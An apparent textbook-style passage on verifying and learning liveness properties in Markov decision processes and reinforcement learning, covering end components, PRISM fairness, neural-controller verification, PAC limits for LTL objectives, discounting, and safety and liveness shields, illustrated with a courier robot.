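A model checker can compute the smallest and largest probability of a formula over all policies, instead of fixing one. Forejt and colleagues describe these as the worst and best possible behaviour. For a courier with an open order, F deliver has a minimum of 0, because one policy always waits, and a maximum of 1, because another delivers at once. These bounds do not show which of the two policies the trained one resembles. When Gross and Spieker checked the whole MDP in their games, they got 1.0 for all four events, including the crossing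 that the trained chicken completes with probability 0.7.

The bounds are informative when the minimum is high or the maximum is low. If the minimum is 1, every policy satisfies the formula with probability 1. If the maximum is 0.6, training cannot produce a policy that satisfies it with probability 0.9.

For properties of endless runs, the calculation depends on where an agent can stay forever. An end component consists of a set of states and a non-empty choice of available actions in each of them, such that

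- every chosen action leads only to states in the set, whatever the outcome of chance, and
- the chosen actions allow the agent to get from any state in the set to any other.

An end component is maximal if no larger end component contains it. *Strategy Improvement for Concurrent Reachability and Safety Games* (2012) equivalently describes an end component's states as a set that some policy turns into a closed class of a Markov chain, where the agent never leaves the set and keeps returning to every state in it.

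A loop doesn't have to be an end component. In one of Forejt and colleagues' examples, a system can attempt a task by a safe procedure, which succeeds with probability 0.3 and otherwise returns the system to the start. The system can repeat this loop many times, but the probability of n rounds without success is only 0.7ⁿ. The loop isn't an end component because every action chosen in an end component must keep the system inside the same set of states, and the safe procedure leaves the loop when it succeeds.

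If the courier has a single order and deliver leads to an absorbing state called Done, the model has two end components: Pending with the action wait, and Done with its self-loop. A theorem by de Alfaro (1999), which *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives* (2025) restates, shows that under any policy, the states and actions that recur infinitely often form an end component with probability 1. The courier therefore either delivers the order or waits in Pending forever, with probability 1.

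### Collapsing end components

End components also cause trouble for the arithmetic. Suppose a delivery attempt succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise loses the parcel. Let x be the highest achievable probability of success from Pending. Waiting leaves this probability unchanged, so x satisfies

x = max(x, 0.9).

Every number from 0.9 to 1 solves this equation, but only 0.9 is correct. An algorithm that starts with an estimate of 1 and repeatedly applies the equation stays at 1. *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs* (Chang and Bansal, 2026) rules out end components among unfinished states for a learning algorithm, because an agent could otherwise postpone finishing forever.

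The standard remedy is to collapse each maximal end component (MEC) into a single state. *Maximizing the Conditional Expected Reward for Reaching the Goal* (2017) defines this MEC quotient, which keeps only those of a component's actions with a positive chance of leaving it. In Pending, this removes wait and leaves deliver, so the equation becomes x = 0.9. The collapse doesn't change the maximum probability of reaching a final state such as Done.

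Collapsing end components can change the minimum probability of reaching Done. In the original model, a policy that always waits reaches Done with probability 0, but the collapsed model no longer contains this policy. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives* therefore adds a STAY action to certain collapsed components, and *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2024) also represents staying inside forever as a separate choice. PRISM's switch for the collapse, -pmaxquotient, applies only to maximum probabilities. Someone checking for endless idling should compute the minimum probability, or first restrict the model to the trained policy.

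Collapsing a component also hides what happens inside it. If customers can place new orders after each delivery, the agent can move between Idle and Pending forever, and the whole courier model becomes one maximal end component. Its quotient is a single state, which doesn't distinguish serving every order from waiting forever. To check R1, the model checker must first combine the MDP with an automaton for the formula, which marks the components where orders remain unserved.

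### PRISM's fairness option

PRISM can also exclude endless waiting by assumption. The switch -fair enables fairness constraints for probability formulas on MDPs. A reply on PRISM's user forum, signed Dave, explains the definition, which comes from *Model Checking for a Probabilistic Branching Time Logic with Fairness* (Baier and Kwiatkowska, 1998):

*A path is fair if, in every state that it visits infinitely often, it takes each available choice infinitely often.*

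A fair path can settle in an end component only if the component includes every action available in its states. The component with the state Pending and the action wait leaves out the action deliver, so no fair path settles there. With the -fair option, the minimum probability of a delivery rises from 0 to 1.

The fairness option applies to every choice in the model, whether the agent, a scheduler or a customer makes it. A developer learns nothing about the trained robot by assuming that the agent chooses fairly, so the developer should set the agent's choices to those of the trained policy before using the option.

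### Customers as chance events

Once the developer has fixed the robot's policy, only the environment's choices remain. Giving these choices probabilities too produces an ordinary Markov chain, in which each formula has a single probability. But random orders with a fixed probability, such as the earlier 0.1 per step, rule out customers who never return, so for the sampled courier the model checker would report that even G F request has probability 1.

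To allow for customers who stay away, the modeller can give Idle two choices, "ask" and "stay away", and assign no probabilities to them. With the robot's policy fixed, the model checker finds the customer behaviour that is worst for each formula. The table shows the results for a sampled courier that starts in Idle.

| Formula | Orders arrive with probability 0.1 | Customers choose freely: minimum | Customers choose fairly: minimum |
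|---|---|---|---|
| R1: every request leads to a delivery | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| R3: every delivery leads to a new request | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| G F request | 1 | 0 | 1 |

With the free choice, R3 again gets the verdict it got with request in B, because customers can order once and never return. The last column uses PRISM's definition of fairness, which brings back the hidden assumption. This is because the robot returns to Idle whenever it delivers, and a fair path that visits Idle infinitely often must contain infinitely many requests.

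R1 has probability 1 in all three columns because it depends on the robot's own random choices. If the modeller had left the robot's choices open too, the minimum for R1 would have been 0, because it would have been calculated for the worst customers and the worst possible robot instead of the particular robot under test.

### Proving liveness for neural controllers

Robots often have real-valued sensor readings, so a program cannot list all their states. Researchers instead translate the network and its environment into constraints and search for a path that violates the property. The methods below account for every possible response of the environment, however improbable. They would therefore reject a courier that samples its actions, because it could wait forever, even though the probability of this is 0. They suit deterministic controllers.

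An early tool for such proofs is whiRL 2.0, which Amir, Schapira and Katz presented in *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). Its predecessor could find violations but could prove most properties only under strong assumptions, such as that runs end after very few steps. The new version uses k-induction. To prove that good states keep occurring, the tool asks a solver for states x₁, …, x_k that satisfy

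T(x₁, x₂) ∧ … ∧ T(x_{k−1}, x_k) ∧ ¬good(x₁) ∧ … ∧ ¬good(x_k),

where T(x, y) means that the system can move from x to y. If no such sequence exists, no run can contain k consecutive states that are not good. If the solver finds a sequence, it may begin in a state that the real system never reaches, so the tool increases k and tries again. In between, it searches for genuine violations from the initial states.

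Amir and colleagues tested the tool on Aurora, a neural network that adjusts how fast a computer sends data over the internet. Aurora receives 30 numbers about its last ten adjustments and has one hidden layer of 48 neurons. They proved that Aurora eventually increases its sending rate if network conditions remain excellent. The proof needed k = 2 and took a few seconds. Proving that Aurora eventually lowers its rate if conditions remain poor needed k = 5 and took about 4.5 hours.

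Each proof also gives a deadline, since at least one of any k consecutive states is good. But k-induction can't prove a liveness property of a system that eventually reaches a good state with no upper limit on the delay.

Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025), in *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, extend verification to all of LTL, to several agents at once and to networks with memory. They prove that formulas about a fixed number of steps are decidable, by translating them into optimization problems with linear constraints. For LTL as a whole, they prove the problem undecidable, so no algorithm can give a correct answer in every case. Their program therefore sometimes returns "unknown". It has three ways to settle a formula of the form F goal:

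| Method | What it finds | Verdict on F goal |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded search | All paths reach the goal within k steps | true |
| Lasso search | A path returns to an earlier state without reaching the goal | false |
| Invariant | The system starts in a set of states that it never leaves and that contains no goal | false |

The simplest lasso is the single step Pending –wait→ Pending, which the robot can repeat forever. A lasso must also return the network's memory to its earlier value. If a network counts its waits, its memory changes at every step, so it can idle forever without completing a lasso. An invariant may still reveal the fault, provided no run of the system ever reaches the goal.

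As in whiRL 2.0, the program can prove "eventually" only by proving a deadline. In one experiment, Hosseini and colleagues checked whether each of three neural-network controllers eventually swings a pendulum nearly upright, using four definitions of "nearly upright" and a search depth of 20 steps. Three of the twelve checks, all for the two-layer network, timed out after 10,000 seconds. Proofs of "always" could be much faster. For another two-layer network, which balances a pole on a cart, the program proved within 12 seconds that the pole stays inside each of four angle limits forever.

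Hosseini and colleagues checked a group of agents that must move to landmarks, but only against bounded versions of G F and F G, with at most nine steps for each operator. The running time grew almost exponentially with the number of steps. They report that the bounded F G formula holds and the bounded G F formula fails. This is impossible under their printed definitions, because a long enough stay at a landmark satisfies both formulas. The labels may have been swapped.

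### Building an agent around its proof

*Deductive Synthesis of Reinforcement Learning Agents for Infinite Horizon Tasks*, by Wang and Zhu, presents VEL-∞, a method that divides an endless task into short legs and verifies a controller for each. This avoids searching for a proof after training. In the paper's main example, an agent must circle through four rooms forever without touching certain walls. Each leg has a starting region and a target region. For each step, the program computes a region containing every state the agent could be in after that step. It then checks that these regions avoid the walls and that the last one lies within the target.

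The set of possible states at the end of a circuit must also lie inside the region where the circuit began. The agent can then start the next circuit under the same conditions, so a finite calculation covers an endless run. Since each leg of the circuit has a verified number of steps, the agent cannot idle on the way.

In the room example, a trained neural network steered the agent into a wall on one leg. VEL-∞ therefore replaces each network with a simpler controller that imitates it but computes each time step's action as a linear function of the state. The training procedure adjusts this controller until verification succeeds. The guarantee applies to the linear controllers, so they are the ones to deploy.

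Wang and Zhu report verified controllers for all eight of their tasks, which included driving a car back and forth across a valley and flying a simulated quadrotor between three points. They compared VEL-∞ with five other learning methods and found that it needed the fewest training steps on all tasks but one. The proofs require known equations of motion and a known limit on disturbances, such as the strongest gust of wind.

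In all eight tasks, the agent can complete every leg by itself, but in the courier's endless task, only a customer can trigger the move from Idle to Pending. If an order might never come, no number of steps guarantees that this leg will finish, and VEL-∞ could verify the cycle only by assuming that the next order arrives by some deadline.

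## What finite experience can teach about endless behaviour

The calculations in the previous section relied on known transition probabilities or equations of motion, which a learning agent usually lacks. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) describes the standard setting. The agent knows its states and actions, and it can use a simulator to take a step, which returns a random next state, or to reset the system to its initial state. However long training lasts, the agent sees only finitely many steps, while the specification may concern an endless run.

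### Exits that nobody has seen

Suppose a robot should stay in a room forever, a requirement written G room. At each step, it has probability p of leaving, and once outside it never returns. If p = 0, G room holds with probability 1. If p is one in a million, the robot stays for n steps with probability 0.999999ⁿ, which tends to 0 as n grows, so G room holds with probability 0. Yet an engineer who watches this robot for 10,000 steps has only about a 1% chance of seeing it leave, because 1 − 0.999999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.01. If it doesn't leave, its log is the same as that of a robot with p = 0. A long enough test would probably reveal this exit but could miss a rarer one.

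The same log is no more help with liveness. If the robot is supposed to leave the room, F leave has probability 0 in the first case and 1 in the second.

Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, turn this difficulty into a theorem. In their example, an agent has two actions in its starting state. One leads to the goal with probability p, the other leads to a dead end with probability p, and otherwise both leave the agent where it is. The agent doesn't know which action is which. Until it has seen an exit it can only guess, and N tries reveal an exit with probability at most 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. To choose well with probability 1 − δ, the agent needs at least

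log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

samples. For δ = 0.1, this is 1,609 samples if p is one in a thousand and about 1.6 million if p is one in a million. Since the agent doesn't know p, no number of samples fixed in advance is enough.

The theorem concerns a guarantee known as "probably approximately correct", or PAC. A learning algorithm has this guarantee for a formula if, for any chosen ε and δ, it finds a policy whose probability of satisfying the formula is within ε of the best possible, and does so with probability at least 1 − δ. The required number of samples may depend on ε, δ, the formula and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the unknown transition probabilities. Yang and colleagues prove:

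*An LTL formula is learnable with a PAC guarantee if and only if it is finitary, which means that some fixed number of steps settles its truth on every path.*

"A delivery happens within the first 50 steps" is finitary, but F deliver, G room and R1 are not. The deadline in "deliver within ten steps of every request" makes it a safety property, but it is still not finitary because it covers every request in an endless run. A PAC guarantee needs a limit on the whole period that the formula describes.

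The proof extends the result from "reach the goal" to every other non-finitary formula by using an infinite path whose verdict could still change after any number of steps. For R1, a run without requests is such a path. The run satisfies R1, but a request followed by endless waiting would violate R1, however late the request came.

Resets don't help, and the theorem covers even algorithms that can sample any action in any state. Yang and colleagues also tested several published algorithms for LTL objectives. In the example with two actions, they varied p from 0.1 to 0.001. More samples made a near-optimal policy more likely, but the algorithms needed more samples as p got smaller.

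### What extra knowledge makes possible

Knowing the smallest positive transition probability removes the obstacle. If every possible outcome of an action has a probability of at least 0.01, trying the action 459 times would reveal an exit, if there is one, with a probability of at least 99%. Developers who wrote the simulator may know such a bound, but for a robot on a real street they would have to guess it.

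How much the developers need to know depends on the property. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives* compares "reach a target" with "visit a target infinitely often". An algorithm can learn the first given an upper bound B on the expected time before a run settles into the states it will keep revisiting. The number of samples per state and action grows as B/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors. The second also requires a lower bound p on certain transition probabilities, and the number of samples grows as 1/p + B/ε². The paper proves that no algorithm can avoid the 1/p term.

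A small example shows where this term comes from. A robot in a hallway can press one of two buttons at each step. The first opens an office for a single visit with probability one in a million, and the second does nothing. The robot always returns to the hallway, so its runs settle almost immediately and B is tiny. Pressing the first button forever gives infinitely many visits with probability 1, while pressing the second gives none. Telling the buttons apart takes on the order of a million tries. An agent rewarded for its average number of visits per step would hardly need to do so, since the two averages differ by only about one in a million.

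### How discounting changes "eventually"

An agent may idle even if it has learned every probability correctly. Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, estimates a value Q(s, a) for taking action a in state s. For F deliver, the natural value is the highest probability of eventual delivery after that action.

Suppose again that a delivery attempt succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise loses the parcel. Then deliver has the value 0.9 in Pending, and so does wait, because the robot can still deliver afterwards. An agent that picks any action with the highest value may therefore wait, and it faces the same tie at the next step. If it always breaks the tie in favour of waiting, it never delivers, even though its value estimates are correct.

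Standard algorithms avoid this by discounting. Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* that these algorithms give a run that first reaches the target at step k a reward of γᵏ, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.95, delivering at once is worth 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855 and waiting one step first is worth only 0.812, so the two options are no longer tied and the robot delivers.

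But if the robot can also take a four-step detour that never loses the parcel, the detour is the best choice for F deliver, because it succeeds with probability 1. Its discounted value is 0.95⁴ ≈ 0.815, which is less than the first option's 0.855, so the agent chooses the first option and risks losing the parcel.

One can read the discount as an assumption that the run has a 5% chance of breaking off at every step. A four-step route then succeeds with probability 0.815, the chance that the run survives all four steps. Discounting thus changes the requirement from succeeding eventually to succeeding before the run breaks off, which may happen at any step.

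A discount factor closer to 1 corrects this particular choice, but other gambles still beat the sure route.

| Discount factor | Sure route of four steps | One-step gamble, chance 0.9 | One-step gamble, chance 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.815 | 0.855 | 0.941 |
| 0.99 | 0.961 | 0.891 | 0.980 |
| 0.999 | 0.996 | 0.899 | 0.989 |

In general, the agent prefers the gamble if its chance of success exceeds γ³. For γ = 0.999, this threshold is about 0.997. Since the agent doesn't know the chance in advance, no discount factor is certain to be high enough.

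Alur and colleagues prove that no translation from reachability (the property of eventually reaching a target) to a discounted reward can preserve optimality without using the transition probabilities. A translation preserves optimality if, whatever the transition probabilities are, every policy that maximizes the reward also maximizes the probability of satisfying the specification. The result holds even if the reward can depend on the history through an automaton called a reward machine.

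Discounted rewards are easier to learn because late events barely affect the score, but this also distorts the specification. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2023) proves that an objective has a PAC guarantee if, for any tolerance, there is a number of steps after which the rest of the path changes the score by less than that tolerance. With γ = 0.95 and a single reward for the first delivery, everything after step 90 changes the score by less than 0.01. F deliver has no such horizon, because a first delivery changes its verdict from false to true however late it happens.

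### Rewards from an automaton

For specifications richer than reachability, researchers usually translate the formula into an automaton that reads the run and tracks how much of the task the agent has completed. They combine the automaton with the MDP and reward the agent when the automaton makes an accepting transition. A run satisfies the formula if it contains infinitely many such transitions. For G F deliver, every delivery is an accepting transition.

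Such methods have parameters, typically discount factors, and policies that are optimal for the reward are also optimal for the formula once the parameters are close enough to their limits. According to Chang and Bansal, how close they must be depends on the transition probabilities, which these methods are designed not to estimate. In the four-step detour, for example, the discount factor must exceed the cube root of the gamble's success probability, which is about 0.965 for a probability of 0.9 and 0.9997 for a probability of 0.999.

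Shao (2025) makes the same complaint on practical grounds in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*. Methods with proofs of optimality need a great many samples, and it is unclear how to set the parameters on which the proofs depend. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023) prove a PAC guarantee for an automaton-based objective of this kind under one fixed setting. However, the guarantee applies to the discounted objective, and the agent may learn that objective perfectly and still gamble.

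### Average reward and absolute liveness

An alternative is to maximize the average reward per step over an endless run. The first thousand steps don't affect this average, just as they don't affect whether deliveries continue forever. Kazemi and colleagues therefore restrict their method to absolute liveness properties, which remain true when any finite sequence is added to the start of a path. In LTL, a formula φ describes such a property if some path satisfies it and φ is equivalent to F φ.

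The formulas F a and a ∨ F b show how absolute liveness differs from ordinary liveness. Both are liveness properties, since any finite sequence can be extended with an a to satisfy the first or a b to satisfy the second. F a is also an absolute liveness property, because adding steps to the front of a path that contains an a does not remove the a. But a ∨ F b is not, because it holds on a path that starts with a and never contains b, and fails if a step with neither is added to the front of that path. The agent's first step can therefore decide whether a ∨ F b holds, but an average over an endless run gives that step no weight.

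The method also requires a communicating MDP, in which some policy leads from any state to any other. An agent that learns in a single lifetime needs this property to be able to recover from every mistake. The original courier is not communicating because nothing leads out of Off, but the version without a stop action is.

A communicating MDP can stop being communicating when it is combined with an automaton. Suppose a robot must eventually stay in its depot for good or eventually stay out of it for good. The automaton guesses which of the two will happen and cannot change its guess. Kazemi and colleagues add an action that restarts the automaton without moving the robot. The agent receives a reward of 1 for each accepting transition and a penalty for each restart.

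They then use differential Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the average reward and subtracts it from the reward at every step. If customers order immediately, a prompt robot makes one delivery every two steps, an average reward of 1/2 per step. Subtracting this average penalises each unnecessary wait by 1/2.

Kazemi and colleagues prove that the method converges to a policy that satisfies the specification with the highest possible probability, provided the penalty is large enough. This threshold on the penalty replaces the one on the discount factor, but it also depends on unknown probabilities, because they determine how often a policy that keeps restarting does so in the long run. In their experiments, the method reliably found optimal policies without resets, including on tasks where earlier methods failed.

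Failures that become rarer and rarer also have no effect on a long-run average. A robot that leaves its depot after one step, then after two, then three, and so on, spends almost all its time there in the long run but never stays there permanently. This behaviour requires unlimited memory, whereas the proof compares only policies with finite memory, whose failures recur at a steady rate if they recur at all.

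### Learning without a discount

No algorithm can offer a PAC guarantee for reachability without extra knowledge, so some researchers aim for convergence in the limit. This requires the learned policies to become optimal with probability 1 as training continues forever.

Palasamudram and colleagues achieve this by guessing the missing lower bound on the positive transition probabilities. In stage k, their algorithm uses 1/2ᵏ as the bound, and also as the tolerance ε and the failure probability δ. The guess is correct from some stage on, which is stage 20 if the least likely transition is an exit with probability one in a million. Eventually the tolerance also falls below the gap between the best policies and the next best, so any policy within the tolerance is optimal. The failure probabilities have a finite sum, so only finitely many stages fail. The algorithm therefore produces optimal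 policies from some stage on, but it cannot signal when it has reached that stage.

This algorithm stores an estimate of every transition probability. Chang and Bansal later presented Quasar, which does without such estimates. Quasar is Q-learning with the discount removed. It fixes the value of target states at 1 and of other final states at 0, and starts all remaining values at 0. After each step from s to s′, it updates

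Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · [max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)],

where the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′, and the step size α shrinks with each visit to the pair (s, a).

In ordinary Q-learning, the discount guarantees convergence because each exact update multiplies the largest error by at most γ. Quasar relies on the time to finish instead. If the unfinished states contain no end components, every policy reaches a final state after a finite expected number of steps. Let T be the largest such number over all states and policies. Chang and Bansal prove that, with errors weighted by the time to finish, each exact update multiplies the largest error by at most 1 − 1/T. If T is 100, this factor is 0.99. The algorithm doesn't need T as an input.

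The guarantee covers the greedy policy. During training, the agent keeps trying random actions, so its success rate may stay below the optimum.

Chang and Bansal tested Quasar on nine standard verification models against the staged algorithm of Palasamudram and colleagues, with 36 hours for each run. The table gives the median number of samples needed to keep the error below 0.01 on six of the models. Its Quasar results are for the version that stores each episode and applies the updates in reverse order.

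| Model | True probability | Quasar | Staged algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| ij.3 | 1 | 5 | 28 million |
| rabin.3 | 1 | 7 | 930 million |
| firewire | 1 | 215 | not achieved |
| pacman | 0.551 | 10,000 | not achieved |
| csma | 0.5 | 10 million | not achieved |
| zeroconf | 0.00002 | 1 | not achieved |

Quasar met the threshold on all nine models, and the staged algorithm met it on two. But the smallest numbers make Quasar look better than it is. The first update of each value replaces it entirely, so one successful episode, replayed backwards, writes the value 1 along its whole path. This estimate is immediately correct if the true probability is 1, but if the true probability is 0.5, the agent needs many episodes to correct it, as on csma. On zeroconf, the starting estimate of 0 is already within 0.01 of the truth, and Quasar's final error equals the true probability to the precision given,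 as it would if the estimate had stayed at 0.

The order of updates matters a great deal. Without reversing it, Quasar still had an error of 1.0 on firewire after 280 million samples, even though every episode reached the goal.

The guarantee does not cover the original courier, because the courier can wait in Pending forever. Chang and Bansal's remedy is to collapse end components first, as they did for pacman, csma and zeroconf. This requires knowing which loops have no exit. An agent that has only samples cannot be sure of this because, as in the earlier room example, a loop may have a one-in-a-million exit that the agent has not yet seen.

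### Resets and time limits

Most of these methods train in episodes and return the agent to its initial state after each one. Kazemi and colleagues argue that this doesn't fit specifications about endless runs. Suppose the courier trains in episodes of 100 steps for G F deliver, and its policy delivers the first order and then stays parked at the customer's door. Joined together, the episodes contain a delivery every 100 steps, which looks like endless service. Once deployed, the courier makes one delivery and stops, because it is no longer reset. If only the first delivery in each episode earns a reward, training doesn't favour a policy that keeps delivering over this one.

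Resets also hide traps. A robot that gets stuck in a corner during training loses at most the rest of the episode, but in use it may stay stuck for the rest of its working life.

A time limit changes the formula. If the learner treats the end of the episode as failure, F deliver becomes "deliver within 100 steps". With a limit of three steps, the safe four-step detour would have value 0 and the gamble 0.9. A time limit makes "always" easier to satisfy rather than harder. A robot that leaves its room with probability 0.001 per step stays inside for a whole 100-step episode about 90% of the time, but it stays forever with probability 0.

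The learner can avoid part of this problem by treating a time limit differently from a real ending. When the task ends, the final state has a known value, such as 1 for a delivery or 0 for a lost parcel. When time runs out, the run could have continued, so the learner should keep its current estimate for the last state. Chang and Bansal cut off episodes after ten times as many steps as there are non-target states. Because each of Quasar's updates uses a single step and the estimate for the next state, the cut-off doesn't count as a failure. But it can still prevent the agent from visiting states that take more steps than the limit to reach.

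Judging each episode as a complete run also causes problems. Under LTLf, an order that arrives at the last step counts against the robot, while under the weak semantics even an order ignored for the whole episode does not. A developer can record why each episode ended and then test the trained robot without resets for much longer than an episode. The parked courier would fail this test quickly, but a robot with a one-in-a-million fault would probably pass.

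## Shields that remove actions, and the agent that is left with none

No finite amount of training can rule out a rare fault, and an agent may do damage while it learns by trial and error. A shield is a program that runs alongside the agent and is meant to prevent such damage by removing or replacing any action that could break a specification. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) applied this idea to reinforcement learning.

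A masked action is one that a shield has removed. It might work if the agent tried it, but the developers have decided not to allow it. A blocked action, by contrast, fails because the environment prevents it.

### From a safety specification to a list of allowed actions

Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate their method with a controller that opens and closes the inflow valve of a hot-water tank. The tank must always hold more than 0 and less than 100 litres. Each second, between 0 and 1 litre flows out, and an open valve adds between 1 and 2 litres. To limit wear, the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds. The controller learns to save energy within these rules.

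A shield that looked only one second ahead could leave this controller with no action. Suppose the valve opens at 95 litres. Two seconds later the tank may hold 99 litres. Keeping the valve open for the third second might then overflow the tank, but closing it would break the three-second rule, so the shield would have to mask both actions. To avoid this, a shield has to forbid opening the valve at 95 litres.

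The method finds such situations in advance by solving a game:

1. A program translates the safety specification into an automaton that reads the run and enters an error state when a violation occurs.
2. The developers write a second automaton, called the abstraction, which describes what the environment can do. For the tank, it contains the ranges of inflow and outflow but no probabilities.
3. The program combines the two automata into a game. In each round the environment picks an observation, such as the new water level, and the controller picks an action. The controller loses if it breaks the specification while the environment keeps to the abstraction.
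4. The program computes the winning region W, the set of states from which the controller can avoid losing forever, whatever the environment does. It can start with all safe states and repeatedly delete those in which some observation leaves the controller without an action that stays in the set.
5. In state g, after observation l, the shield allows exactly the actions a for which the next state δ(g, l, a) is in W.

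The game for the tank has 602 states. The resulting shield forbids opening the valve above 93 litres, because three seconds of maximum inflow would raise the level from 94 litres to the forbidden 100. When the tank runs low, the shield keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, which is enough to last three seconds without inflow.

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that this shield always leaves at least one action. If the current state is in W, the controller has a winning strategy with an action for every possible observation. After that action, the rest of the strategy still wins, so the next state is also in W and the shield allows the action. The same argument applies to every later state. The proof requires the initial state to be in W. If it isn't, no controller can guarantee the specification, and the developers have to change the specification or the equipment.

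They also prove that the shield masks no more actions than necessary. For every masked action, some environment is consistent with the abstraction and everything observed so far, and in that environment the action leads to a violation with positive probability whatever the agent does afterwards.

Both proofs depend on the abstraction. If a burst pipe fills the tank faster than the abstraction permits, the game counts as won from then on, so the shield allows every action and no longer provides any protection.

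### Before or after the agent's choice

A preemptive shield gives the agent the list of allowed actions before it chooses, so the agent acts in an MDP that contains only those actions. A post-posed shield lets the agent choose first and replaces the choice only if it is unsafe, so developers can add one to a finished policy. An agent that trains behind a post-posed shield may never learn to avoid unsafe actions, because the shield always replaces them. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore keep the shield running after training.

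A shield that replaces unsafe actions can leave the agent idling forever. In the basic version, the shield substitutes an arbitrary safe action, but always the same one in a given situation. Suppose a courier robot faces a doorway too narrow to pass safely. Its greedy policy proposes driving through, and the shield substitutes waiting. Nothing has changed at the next step, so the same thing happens again. Alshiekh and colleagues suggest that the agent instead submit a ranking of actions, from which the shield takes the first safe one. If the robot ranks a safe detour second, it takes the detour.

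### When every action carries some risk

A winning strategy must succeed against everything the abstraction allows, however improbable. On a busy warehouse floor there may be no such strategy, because another vehicle could always do something unexpected. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues therefore allow small risks in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2020). For each action α in a state, a model checker computes val(α), the lowest accident probability the agent can still achieve after taking α. They call the smallest of these values optval.

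An obvious rule is to mask every action whose risk exceeds a fixed limit. But if the agent has two actions with risks of 0.02 and 0.05, a limit of 0.01 masks both. Jansen and colleagues instead compare each action with the best one available. For a number δ between 0 and 1, their shield keeps α if and only if

δ · val(α) ≤ optval.

The shield keeps only the safest actions when δ = 1 and masks nothing when δ = 0. In the example, it always keeps the first action and masks the second if δ · 0.05 > 0.02, or δ > 0.4.

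They prove in their deadlock lemma that the shielded MDP is free of deadlocks if and only if the original MDP is. This is because the safest action always satisfies the condition, since δ · optval cannot exceed optval. They warn that a stricter shield may produce deadlocks. It computes risks by assuming that the agent will later make the worst possible choices, then applies an absolute limit.

The relative rule has its own weakness when one action carries no risk. Suppose the courier can wait with risk 0 or deliver with risk 0.001. Then optval is 0, and δ · 0.001 ≤ 0 is false for every positive δ, so the shield masks delivery and leaves only waiting.

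| Risks of the two actions | Absolute limit of 0.01 | Relative limit with δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 and 0.05 | masks both | keeps the first |
| 0.02 and 0.03 | masks both | keeps both |
| 0 and 0.001 | keeps both | keeps the first |

Jansen and colleagues suggest temporarily lowering δ when the agent stops making progress, which helps if the safest action has a small positive risk. In the last row, this has no effect until δ reaches exactly 0, when the shield allows every action, even those certain to cause an accident. A developer could avoid this problem by having the shield keep any action that meets either the absolute or the relative limit. The safest action and the delivery would still always remain available.

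Neither rule limits the risk of an accident over a whole run. Even a tiny risk makes an accident certain if the risk recurs forever, so Jansen and colleagues compute risks only for the next few steps.

They tested the shield on the arcade game Pac-Man, in which the player collects dots in a maze while being chased by ghosts. The shield used a ten-step lookahead. The table gives averages over 300 training episodes.

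| Maze and number of ghosts | Score without shield | Score with shield | Win rate without shield | Win rate with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7, one ghost | −359.6 | 535.3 | 0.04 | 0.84 |
| 17 × 6, two ghosts | −195.6 | 253.9 | 0.04 | 0.40 |
| 17 × 10, three ghosts | −220.8 | −40.5 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| 27 × 25, four ghosts | −129.3 | 339.9 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

In the smallest maze, the shield helped the agent finish the task as well as stay safe, because being caught ends the game. In the largest maze, the agent survived long enough to collect many more dots but never won. Jansen and colleagues explain that looking ten steps ahead is not enough to keep several ghosts from surrounding the player.

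### Safety by standing still

A shield without deadlocks always leaves the agent an action, but this action may be useless. If the specification requires only that the courier not collide with anyone, and waiting is safe, waiting forever satisfies it. Alshiekh and colleagues leave the task itself to the reward, which may or may not lead the agent to deliver.

Masking can also invalidate an earlier liveness result. If the shield masks deliver in Pending, the sampled courier's probability of eventual delivery drops from 1 to 0, even under a fairness assumption. The developers therefore need to repeat the model check on the shielded policy.

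The method used to shield for safety doesn't work for liveness. A safety shield masks an action if the agent could no longer guarantee the specification after taking it. For F deliver, a single wait never has this effect, because the courier can still deliver at the next step. The shield would therefore allow every wait, even though waiting forever violates the specification.

F deliver ("eventually deliver") has no most permissive strategy. A strategy that delivers after at most ten waits satisfies it, and so does one with a limit of a hundred or a million. Each higher limit allows more behavior, but a strategy that allowed everything permitted under any of these limits would also allow waiting forever. Enforcing any one limit would replace F deliver with a deadline.

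### STARs: a shield that also enforces progress

*Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) presents Strategy-Template-based Adaptive Runtime Shields (STARs), which enforce liveness without a fixed deadline. The method covers all ω-regular specifications, a class that includes everything LTL can express. Developers add the shield to a finished policy that assigns a probability to each action. To compute the shield, they need to know which states can follow which, but not the transition probabilities or the rewards.

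A program first solves a game between the agent and its environment. It then extracts a strategy template from the solution. The template uses three kinds of condition to describe infinitely many winning strategies rather than just one.

| Part of the template | Condition on an infinite run | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe actions | The run never contains them | Driving into a stairwell |
| Co-live actions | The run contains them only finitely often | Leaving the depot, if the robot must eventually stay there |
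| Live groups | If the run visits the group's states infinitely often, it takes the group's actions infinitely often | Delivering in Pending |

The condition for live groups is strong fairness for a task, which the shield enforces, so nobody has to assume it.

The three conditions never conflict. Every state has an action that is neither unsafe nor co-live, and in every state of a live group, at least one such action is also live. A safety shield guarantees only that some action remains, while a template also guarantees that the agent keeps an action that makes progress wherever the specification requires one.

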